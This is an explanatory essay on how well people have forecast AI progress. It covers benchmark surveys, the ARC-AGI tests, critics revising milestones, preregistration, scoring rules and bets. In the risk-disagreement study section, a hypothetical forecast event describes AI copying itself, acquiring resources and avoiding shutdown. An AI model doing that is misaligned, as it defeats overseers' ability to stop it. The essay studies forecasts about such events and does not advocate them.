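### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

By the end of 2024, forecasters had seen several years of underestimates and could have adjusted for them. AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked 421 people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI analysed the results.

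| Question | Level when the survey ran | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
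| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These benchmark forecasts were much better than the ones for 2022. Two were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The forecasters seem to have overreacted slightly to one surprise, when OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to about 24% while the survey was open. The median forecast then went from about 30% below the eventual result to about 10% above it.

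The revenue forecasts were the furthest off, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure. But tripling the correct figure would still have yielded only $19.2 billion. Only 58% of respondents' 80% confidence ranges contained the true revenue, compared with 87% for SWE-bench. Even people who expected very rapid progress underestimated how much customers would pay for AI. They also expected the public to worry about AI more than it did.

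Forecasters who expected machines to surpass people by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. As in the tournament, one year's scores gave little indication of who was right about the longer term.

AI Digest opened another survey for 2026, which nobody can fully score until the year is over. One individual forecaster already seems to have underestimated AI progress in 2026. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews the blog's ten forecasts from January. By early March, the blog's estimate of how long a software task AI could handle looked too low. By August, its prediction that AI couldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal seemed to have failed too, although a closer look made that less clear.

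### What came late

Forecasters have also been too optimistic about some tasks. The 2016 experts were 90% sure that a program would beat the best Angry Birds players by 2022, and none had by the time Alexander wrote. They expected machines to fold laundry as well as people by about 2021, but the experts surveyed in 2022 said 2027. The Angry Birds miss is less certain, because the survey asked what a leading laboratory could do if it chose to, and perhaps none seriously tried. That explanation is less plausible for laundry, since a robot that could fold it would be worth a great deal of money.

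Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found a similar split in 69 settled questions. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers, so they showed no overall bias. Prieto warns that some of these measures have little to do with AI. One tracked supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

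Driverless taxis may be the next technology to fall short of expert forecasts. They provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in late 2024, and the median expert on a large panel expected 7.3% in 2027, which requires the share to triple every year. The superforecaster Dan Mayland, interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, expected 2.2%, assuming the share would only double each year. He thought the experts had given too little weight to regulators and to the work of expanding city by city.

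### Asking the same people again

The rounds of Grace's survey can't show whether anyone changed their mind, because only 45 of about 740 respondents in 2022 had also answered in 2016. The taxi forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which was designed to fix this problem. Since June 2025 it has put questions every month to more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that asking the same people repeatedly may help separate real changes of opinion from noise.

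One of the panel's benchmark forecasts soon proved too low. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this was five of 15 problems and that earlier models had together solved three, so the jump was smaller than it seemed.

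In the spring of 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task, measured in hours of expert work, that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and Anthropic's Mythos model raised it to 3.1 before the survey closed.

These cases are good evidence that some forecasts were too low, but weaker evidence of a general bias. A forecast for December proves too low as soon as a score passes it, even early in the year, but can't prove too high until December is over. The first forecasts that can be judged from any new panel will therefore tend to be underestimates.

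The panel's opinions about AI's broader effects have changed only slightly. In the summer of 2025, and again nine months later, members rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the ratings of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier rating, and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point.

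Members may have been right to change their forecasts only slightly, since someone can be surprised by a programming score and still doubt that it has much bearing on society in 2040. But the institute hadn't asked them in advance how far such a score would move them, as Christiano had asked himself about the olympiad. An outsider therefore can't tell whether they weighed the result carefully or just stuck with their earlier views.

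### When the written question misses the event

The panel's most relevant forecast for 2026 was about mathematics. Experts and superforecasters both gave about a 20% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2030. AI solved two of them, Navier–Stokes and Riemann, before 2027 began, but the question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says so. Clay requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Mayland had noticed this rule and gave only a 2% chance for 2027, but 40% for 2030. His 2% forecast will almost certainly earn an excellent score despite the two solutions.

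A US government order in June 2026 nearly met another of the panel's criteria. Members had given a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after that survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that the order didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

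The institute also corrected one of its own reports. It first wrote that experts gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, but they had predicted that 23% of the panel would choose that scenario as the closest match to reality. An expert could be nearly certain that the scenario won't happen and still expect a quarter of the panel to choose it.

### Forecasting when AI would match the forecasters

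The panel also predicted when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test the institute runs. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) stresses that many of those who gave early dates also said the result wouldn't mean much. Many questions concern weather, sport and financial data, which suit machines. The human scores come from a single round in 2024, and new systems enter every two weeks, so one may eventually win by chance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in this view, but the panel members wrote down their objections while people were still ahead.

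By July 2026 several systems had probably matched the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked slightly above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets, which often require judgement about one-off events. That weakens the objection about weather and sport, though the difference was well within the margin of error. The objection about old human scores still applies, and the institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in the autumn.

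## When changing the test is justified

Several members of the forecasting panel explained, while people still outperformed machines on ForecastBench, why a machine's win there would mean little. They can repeat the objection now without appearing to make an excuse. Many critics object to a milestone only after a machine has reached it, and others then have to judge whether those critics have learned something or are protecting a belief.

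### The case for revising a milestone, and the case against

Most milestones are proxies. People pick a task because everyone who could do it so far also had some larger ability, but a machine can do the task without that ability. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe described a program of about 960 lines that beat the average human score on some IQ tests and could do nothing else. It would be absurd to call that program intelligent just to stay consistent with an earlier choice of test.

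In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet points out that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn it. A program's designers can produce the same skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited practice. The program is a product of their intelligence, and Chollet thinks people who complain about the AI effect confuse that product with the process of intelligence. On his view, skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to learn many new tasks. Someone who discovers that search is enough to play chess well has therefore learned something true about chess, and should revise their test of intelligence.

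Every machine differs from a person in countless ways, so a critic who looks for a missing ingredient after a machine passes the test will always find one. Suppose a critic would object to 95% of the systems that lack an ability and to 90% of those that have it. An objection from this critic raises the odds that the ability is missing by a factor of only 95/90, or about 1.06. The objection may still be correct, but others have to check it for themselves. A critic who reasons this way can also keep the same belief about machines no matter what they do.

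### Four questions

These questions help to tell an honest revision from a convenient one:

1. Did anyone state the reservation before the result?
2. Would it also disqualify people who pass?
3. Does the critic name a next milestone and say what reaching it would change?
4. Does the critic now put less trust in the judgement that chose the first test?

A critic who states a reservation about a test early can't then treat years of failure on it as strong evidence against machines, and can't have tailored the reservation to the result. An early reservation counts even if somebody else stated it, as with the Winograd schemas, because the test's designers had the chance to answer it. But an early date isn't enough if the objection is compatible with any performance, as John Searle's 1980 objection is.

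An objection to a machine's passing result is weaker if it also applies to people who pass. "It only recombines what it has read", for example, is true of many law students. The critic can reply, as Chollet does, that the same performance means less in a machine. That reply is fair if the critic can point to something that nearly everyone who passes can do and the machine can't. Deep Blue, for instance, could not answer simple questions about chess. Without such an example, the critic is only asserting that people have something extra.

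The third question has two parts because a critic who names a harder task without saying what success would show will have the same argument again when an AI system completes that task.

People skip the last question most often. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate a chance from a short record. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real ones. If a critic's first two tests both failed to detect what they were meant to detect, the rule gives the third a (0 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 25%, chance of working. Nobody should take that figure literally, but the critic has reason to be less confident in the third test than in the first.

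A critic's reservation can do badly on all four questions and still be true. The questions help readers judge how far to rely on the critic's word, but determining whether the critic is right requires evidence about the machine.

### What Chollet expected of ARC

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at tasks it has not seen. His 2019 paper introduced a test of this, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later called ARC-AGI-1). Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and an unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern or extend a diagonal line until it rebounds off an obstacle. The solver has to draw the correct output for a new grid, square by square, and gets three tries. Solving the puzzles requires no language or factual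 knowledge, only ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry.

Chollet also predicted that if a machine solved ARC as well as people do, users could teach it a wide range of human tasks from a handful of examples. He called this claim "highly speculative" and compared it with Allen Newell's unfulfilled hopes for chess. He warned that ARC might contain shortcuts, that nobody had shown that its scores predicted anything outside the test, and that its format gave the solver too little chance to experiment. He was less cautious about methods, and wrote that existing machine learning, including deep learning, could not meaningfully approach ARC.

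### o3 and its bill

For years he seemed right. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best score was 20% in 2020 and still about 34% in early 2024, although developers had by then scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 76% at an estimated $200 per puzzle and 88%, above the nominal human level, at an estimated $20,000. The version of o3 that OpenAI later released scored 53% at its medium setting.

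According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI s o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*, the expensive version of o3 used 172 times as much computing as the cheapest, and the researcher Toby Ord pointed out that it made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle.

The cost of running o3 was a fair objection, since people solve these puzzles cheaply, but Chollet had only partly stated it in advance. His 2019 paper mentions that comparisons might also consider computing and energy, yet ARC's score counted only the puzzles solved. The objection also weakened quickly, and cost is no longer enough reason to dismiss o3. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard for the harder second version of ARC, using four graphics chips for twelve hours.

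### Two successors

ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025, three months after o3's result. It kept the grids but combined several rules in one puzzle, and the released version of o3 scored 3%. Chollet and colleagues had begun work on the new test in late 2021, so o3's result did not prompt it. They had found that the entries in the 2020 competition together solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, and that most of them used brute-force search through possible programs. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, adds that most of the original puzzles need only one or two steps of reasoning.

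The winning score in the 2025 competition was 24%. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams passed 85% that year, led by Yi-Chia Chen with 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that Chen's system ran offline on hidden puzzles.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the grids with small games that come without instructions, which met Chollet's 2019 wish for a test that lets the test-taker experiment. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, defines the score for each level as the number of moves a good human player needed divided by the number the machine needed, squared. A machine that takes three times as many moves as the person gets 11%. An AI beats the test if it matches human efficiency, on average, across hidden games.

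When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored 0.5%. In May, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, reported a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5. In July, the best verified score was 7.78%, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* by Zeng, Wang and colleagues. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own memory features. Faisal reports that by December GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with those features, and Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard software with 81.2%.

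### Did ARC's designers move the goalposts?

The designers gave good advance notice of their changes. Chollet had named the possibility of shortcuts and the lack of interaction in 2019, and the second version was under way three years before o3. When the designers launched the third version, they ruled out scores on the public games and released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. That rule already excluded the score of about 99% that Zeng and colleagues reported on those games in July.

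The *ARC-AGI-3* paper raises a newer reservation. It suggests that companies trained models on huge numbers of similar puzzles, which would greatly reduce the need to work anything out during the test. In one check, Google's Gemini 3 named the colours correctly although the prompt contained only numbers. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC data, but it doesn't show how much that raised the score. Training on similar puzzles would also count against the original design, because Chollet had meant to use only puzzles that developers could not easily generate in bulk.

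*PotARCin* (2026) returns to ARC-AGI-1 and tests whether a model that has found a rule can reuse it in closely related cases. This is a better way to address the suspicion than writing harder puzzles.

The designers call the tests fully solvable by humans, but they mean only that at least two people solved each puzzle or game. Testers solved 66% of the ARC-AGI-2 items they attempted, so a reservation that demanded more than Chen's 91.25% would disqualify most testers.

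The standard software for ARC-AGI-3 raises a similar problem. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected that OpenAI's model did far better when it could retain its reasoning between moves and condense a long history. The objection fails the question about timing, because OpenAI raised it after a poor result for its own product. But anyone could test the claim by changing the settings, and human players do remember their earlier thinking. The higher score is therefore the fairer comparison with people. The lower one is still useful for comparing companies' models under equal conditions, and ARC Prize now publishes both. Astra's 99.9% run still cost about $340 a game, while human testers cost about $13 for each game they tried.

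The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* had raised the possibility that same month that the low scores were an artefact that would disappear once models had better memory. This reservation about the failure came before the success and turned out to be largely correct.

The designers explain less well what success would change. Their paper says the official leaderboard should help the public sense how close models are to human-level general intelligence. If the public was meant to conclude from a score of 0.5% that machines were far away, it should conclude from a score of nearly 100% that they are much closer. ARC Prize partly accepts this in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which calls Astra a "step-function change" but declines to call it general intelligence. The foundation says it had warned at the launch that a top score would not be proof of general intelligence. The designers'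 paper makes the point less directly, by calling the gap between AI and general intelligence "definitionally a moving target".

If the gap between people and machines is defined as one that moves, no score could persuade someone who takes that definition literally that it has closed. But the ARC-AGI series has a natural end, when nobody can write a test that ordinary people pass and machines fail. The first three versions were tests of that kind. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will require genuinely new ideas. If ordinary testers can't produce them either, the designers will have changed what they are measuring.

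ARC Prize deserves credit on the last question. It had expected machines to need many more moves than people even when they solved a game, and after Astra's result it reported that it had been wrong.

### Defenders and critics of the series

*Summits and Goalposts*, an essay written when models still scored near zero on ARC-AGI-3, defends the succession of ARC versions using the philosopher Imre Lakatos's distinction between progressive and degenerating research programmes. A progressive programme makes new predictions. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers calculated where an unseen planet must be, and Johann Galle found Neptune there. Ptolemy's followers were working in a degenerating programme, because the epicycles they added fitted old observations and predicted nothing new. The essay counts ARC as progressive because each version specifies in advance which ability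 is missing and how to detect it.

ARC Prize deserves credit for defending ARC-AGI-4 before anyone knew how the third version would fare. But its prediction about efficiency failed within six months, unlike the prediction of Neptune, which Galle confirmed. A programme that makes risky predictions is better than one that makes none, but it should still lose some credibility when they fail.

Some critics reject the definition of intelligence behind the series. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that intelligence is just efficient learning, though he grants that efficient learning is one sign of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the tests may measure aptitude at one kind of puzzle. Frieder's account partly supports this, since he credits his high scores to many separate choices of design and training. The objection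 applies much less to Astra, a general model that people also use for mathematics and programming.

ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years, ARC-AGI-2 less than two, and ARC-AGI-3 under six months. Even if no single version detects general intelligence, these shrinking times are also evidence that machines are taking less time to acquire each new ability the test's designers choose.

### The same questions for earlier milestones

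The table applies the four questions to one well-known revision of each earlier milestone. A "yes" always favours the critic.

| Milestone and revision | Stated before? | Spares people who pass? | Next milestone and its meaning? | Less trust in own judgement? | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess needs no thought (Hofstadter) | No | Yes | No | Only later | Deep Blue's parts were useful only for chess |
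| AlphaGo's method may not work outside games (Marcus) | Partly | Yes | Partly | Had not chosen the test | AlphaGo couldn't read, but other programs soon could |
| Winograd schemas need no common sense (their designers) | By others | Yes | Partly | Yes | They admitted that their inferences were false |
| The bar exam tests rules more than practice (Narayanan and Kapoor) | No | Yes | Partly | Had not chosen the test | Invented precedents were a fault the exam never tested |
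| The IMO gold needed no new ability (Burnham) | Yes | No | Partly | No | Difficulty ratings support him, but students won gold on the same problems |
| The Riemann proof needed a guide and a proof checker (Marcus) | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Proofs are unusually easy to check, but mathematicians get help too |

Some of these verdicts are close. Marcus raised his doubt about AlphaGo after it beat Fan Hui but before it played Lee Sedol. He gets a "yes" for the Riemann hypothesis because the terms of his bet with Brundage include what success would show. Burnham's "no" on people does little to weaken his case, because he was arguing about how surprising the gold was and did not claim that the models lacked something the students had.

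Critics do worst on the question about their own judgement. They can easily find fault with a test without admitting a mistake of their own, and both Burnham and Marcus left out the forecast that had gone wrong.

### When optimists drop the consequences

Optimists have a matching fault. They count the milestone as met and forget what they said would come with it.

ARC is a mild example. In 2019 Chollet suggested that a machine with human-level scores could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few examples. *ARC-AGI-3* says the main achievement of the first two tests was to signal the arrival of reasoning models and coding agents. It also says these models can automate work only where they have enough knowledge of the field and an exact way to check answers, which is much narrower than what Chollet suggested. Either his suggestion was wrong or the models passed without the ability he had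 in mind, and the paper doesn't say which. Chollet had at least called his idea speculative, whereas the press release about GPT-4's bar result gave no such caveat.

Optimists should become less confident when a consequence they predicted fails to appear. In the worked example at the start, success raised the probability of H, the arrival of general intelligence within fifteen years, from 20% to 43%. Suppose the optimist also predicted that a practical result would follow within two years, with an 80% chance if H is true and 20% if it is false. If the two years pass without that result, the odds of H fall by a factor of four, from 3:4 to 3:16. The probability of H is then about 16%, which is lower than before the machine succeeded. An optimist who still cites the success and stays at 43% is ignoring the evidence against H.

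The usual defence is that companies take time to adopt new tools. This is a good defence from someone who, like Barnett, had separated test scores from economic effects beforehand. But a law firm can put a new graduate to work within weeks of the bar results. An optimist who says that a machine that passed the same exam needs years of adaptation concedes the sceptic's point that passing means less for a machine than for a person.

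## Commitments made in advance that make updating more honest

An optimist who says, after a machine passes the bar exam, that adaptation will take years may have expected slow adoption all along or may have only just come up with that explanation. Outsiders can tell only if the optimist wrote down a forecast beforehand. Scientists have tested one form of written commitment, preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data.

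### What preregistration does for scientists

A researcher who chooses the analysis after seeing the data can try several and report the one that worked. Parapsychology shows how much this matters. Most scientists think there is no effect to find, so honest experiments should seldom succeed. *Study preregistration* compared experiments in a parapsychology registry with unregistered ones. The data supported 16 of the 100 registered hypotheses and 95 of the 204 unregistered hypotheses.

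Registered reports are stricter because a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone collects data, so the editor can't reject a paper for having a dull result. *Practical routes to preregistration* dates the format to 2013 and counts more than 300 journals that have adopted it. In parapsychology, *Registered reports* found statistically significant results in 8.4% of the tests in registered reports and 28.4% of those in ordinary papers, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance alone.

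Neither comparison assigned researchers at random, and people who register their plans may be more careful anyway. Registration doesn't seem to make research much less original. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated registered reports as much more rigorous than ordinary papers and no less novel or creative.

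Preregistration fixes what counts as a success, but most arguments about AI milestones are about what success would show. Nobody seems to have compared AI forecasters who commit in advance with those who don't, so the case for the practices below rests mainly on reasoning and individual examples.

### Writing both probabilities down

The most useful commitment is to record three probabilities before the outcome is known: that the larger hypothesis is true, that the milestone will be reached if the hypothesis is true, and that it will be reached if the hypothesis is false. Together they determine how much to update if the milestone is reached and if it is missed, so nobody can quietly decide after a success that it was bound to happen anyway. Forecasters have to spend an hour or so thinking and risk looking foolish.

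Scoring rules can give people a reason to state their real forecast. Suppose someone privately gives a milestone probability p but publishes q. Their Brier score will be (1 − q)² if a machine reaches the milestone and q² if none does, so the score they should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Lower scores are better. The forecaster can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only if they publish what they believe. Using the distance between the forecast and the outcome as the score would not encourage honest forecasts, because someone who believed 60% would do best by publishing 100%.

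Scoring forecasts rewards honesty only on questions that can be resolved. A forecast about a milestone may be scored within a year, but nobody can score a promise to move from 20% to 43% on general intelligence until the question about general intelligence is resolved. Until then, outsiders can only check that the two later probabilities, one if the milestone is reached and one if it isn't, average to the present one when weighted by the chance of each outcome.

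Stating probabilities in advance doesn't make people update by them. Tetlock asked his political experts how likely events were if their own view was right and if a rival view was right. He later compared how much they changed their beliefs with how much those probabilities implied they should. CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, uses his term "reputational bets" for such statements in its summary of his book. Even the foxes, his better forecasters, changed their beliefs too little, and Tetlock could measure the shortfall because he had their probabilities in writing.

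### Hard cases, arbiters and near misses

However carefully people word a milestone, something unforeseen will happen and each side will prefer the reading that suits it. They can decide in advance who gets the benefit of the doubt, as Litt did when he promised to lean toward his opponent. This takes extra drafting, and the resulting rules can be too strict. A rule that waits for the Clay Mathematics Institute to accept a proof avoids disputes about whether the proof is correct, but it can also make a skeptical forecaster look right about a year in which AI solved two Millennium problems.

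An arbiter prevents people from judging their own predictions. Gwern's ruling ended the argument over whether Scott Alexander had won his image bet, although critics kept arguing about what the win meant. Edwin Chen, who had judged the earlier images, had stopped answering messages by then, so it makes sense to name a substitute in advance. There are many such examples, but no controlled evidence on how much an arbiter helps.

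Making a separate forecast for each of several increasingly difficult milestones keeps one point on an exam from deciding the whole result. The ranked probability score gives partial credit for such forecasts. For an olympiad, it adds up the Brier scores for "at least bronze", "at least silver" and "at least gold". If a machine wins gold, a forecaster who was certain of silver gets a penalty of 1, and one who was certain of no medal gets 3. The forecaster has to supply more numbers, and should also say what reaching each milestone would imply about the larger hypothesis.

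Ajeya Cotra, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, used a simpler version for 2026. In each of five areas, she named one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. When the harder task includes the easier one, these odds imply a 20% chance that AI does both, a 60% chance that it does only the easier one, and a 20% chance that it does neither. Over many such pairs, a result of "both" more than 20% of the time would mean that the forecaster underestimates AI, and a result of "neither" more than 20% of the time would mean that they overestimate it.

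| Area | Easier task (80%) | By mid-August | Harder task (20%) | By mid-August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at a new card game | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes | Not done |
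| Making games | Make a passable visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent text adventure or visual novel | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Cotra decided she had set the two film tasks too close together, so the second added little. The mathematics paper was ambiguous because AI had found proofs good enough for a top journal, but readers doubted it could explain them well enough to write the paper on its own. She estimated that AI was reaching the tasks 30–50% faster than she had predicted.

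In January she had also given a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year. After grading the tasks, she wrote that she didn't necessarily need to raise such estimates "mechanically". One of her reasons was that she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI. That is a good reason, but she already knew in January how she had picked them. The paired forecasts clearly measured her error about the tasks, but she could still decide afterwards what that error meant.

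### Twenty-two people try to agree on what would change their minds

The most thorough attempt to collect written updates about AI took place in April and May 2023. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The two groups disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median member of the concerned group gave this a 25% chance, and the median sceptic gave it 0.1%.

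Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated in an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side in which they tried to summarise each other's views. They and the researchers came up with about 250 events that might change people's minds by 2030. For 33 of these, participants spent up to ten minutes estimating the chance of the event and the risk of catastrophe if it happened. They spent about an hour on each of four others, some of which repeated the quick questions. The researchers then calculated the risk if the event did not happen.

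The table gives the median answers for six events. Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row don't have to balance the way one person's answers would.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1.00% / 0.10% |
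| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1.00% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are formally at war for at least a year | 12% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| AI, on its own initiative, sways a democratic election | 2% | 20% / 21% | 0.3% | 1.00% / 0.10% |
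| AI solves the Collatz conjecture or an open Hilbert or Millennium problem | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

By the end, the concerned group's median was 20% and the other group's was 0.12%. The small convergence owed little to the debate, since three of the six concerned members who lowered their estimates attributed this to how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring. Each side could summarise the other's arguments accurately, so misunderstanding doesn't explain their remaining disagreement.

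The event most likely to bring the two sides closer was the first, a finding by the evaluation group METR or a similar project. For a typical pair, learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap. Most of that would come from the concerned group becoming less worried if evaluators found nothing, because the sceptics thought a positive finding very unlikely. A person whose forecast is 0.1% can't coherently expect it to move much anyway.

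For both the superforecasters and the safety researchers, the most informative event was people like themselves changing their minds. That is a weak commitment, because it leaves open what evidence would persuade either group. Events that people often argue about, such as faster American economic growth or a law requiring AI to be tested before release, would not have changed the view of the median member of either group.

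The study also shows that ten minutes is too short. The researchers asked about two events twice, first in a quick question and later in a long one. One event was a pair of escalating disasters caused by AI, the second of which killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $10 billion of damage. The median concerned member put the risk of catastrophe after such disasters at 37% in the quick round and 17% in the long one. The sceptics' figure rose from 0.32% to 1.3%. If answers can change this much with an hour's thought, a quick answer is a poor basis for holding anyone to an update.

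Longer questions could still be unclear. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement asked whether an AI would count as avoiding shutdown if its other copies started a replacement, or only if it could break into secure computing centres. Breaking in is far harder, and participants may have interpreted the question differently.

### The mathematics event has apparently happened

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis both appear to meet the criterion in the table's last row. A panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, must judge that prompts to an AI system produced the key pieces of the solution. Some might dispute whether the Riemann proof qualifies because of Alpöge's guidance, but the criterion requires only one problem.

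Both groups thought AI was unlikely to solve such a problem, so the result counts against their forecasts, but their answers give them almost no reason to change their estimates of the risk. The median sceptic's answers implied no update, and the concerned group's estimate of the risk was slightly lower if AI solved such a problem than if it didn't. Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the warning sign that people had most often named in advance, yet 11 people selected for their concern about AI said in 2023 that a result of this kind would hardly increase their worry.

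The participants' calm would therefore be consistent with what they wrote, but it may be wrong. They gave ten-minute answers and may have imagined a narrow mathematical program, whereas the winners were general language models. Someone who now thinks the result matters more can say so and identify the 2023 number as the mistake.

At least two other events on the list have come close to happening. One was an AI being more accurate in 2030 than a team of ten superforecasters on 100 questions, to which the concerned group gave a 33% chance and the sceptics 19%. Several systems have probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, though that is a different test. Both groups thought AI would probably write 10,000 lines of bug-free code before 2030, and people still disagree about whether it can.

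### Bets and locked-up money

A bet discourages exaggeration because a person who has to pay for a mistake has a reason to state a forecast they believe. It can also produce a clear concession, as it did when Barnett and Litt admitted defeat early. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) makes a similar case for contests in which many people answer the same questions. Scores make it harder for forecasters to say that an event almost happened or will happen later. Those who lose can still dismiss the loss as trivial, and a commentator whose audience likes the message may lose little by doing so.

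Long bets also have a financial cost. The Long Now Foundation runs Long Bets, the registry that holds Kurzweil and Kapor's wager on the Turing test. Gwern's *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* describes its rules as of 2017. Someone paid $50 to publish a prediction, an opponent could then match a stake of at least $200 at even odds, and the winner's charity got the money. The bet had to run for at least two years. The foundation invested the stakes cautiously and kept half of the growth.

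Gwern assumed that the stakes would grow by 3% a year for the charity, compared with 7% in a stock market fund. Over t years, a bettor with probability p of winning does better for the charity than by investing the money only if

2p × 1.03ᵗ > 1.07ᵗ

To do as well on average as putting the stake in a stock market fund, the bettor must be 54% sure of winning a two-year bet and 73% sure of winning a ten-year one. After about 18 years, even certainty isn't enough. Kurzweil and Kapor's bet lasts 27 years. On these assumptions, the winner's charity will get about 4.4 times one man's stake, while the fund would have grown that stake to about 6.2 times its size.

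In 15 years Long Bets had attracted only 29 bets, and Warren Buffett's million-dollar wager against hedge funds accounted for nearly all the money. Gwern found about 41 predictions that looked profitable to bet against, but few or none of the people who had made them agreed to bet. They may have cared more about announcing a prediction than about testing it. The site's even-odds rule also excludes many honest disagreements. Christiano put the chance of a gold medal at 8% and Yudkowsky put it at 16%, so neither would have bet on one at even odds.

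Prediction markets allow other odds and let people sell their positions early. But prices in a thin market can be badly wrong, as when the price on P versus NP being solved by the end of 2027 jumped from 5% to more than 50%.

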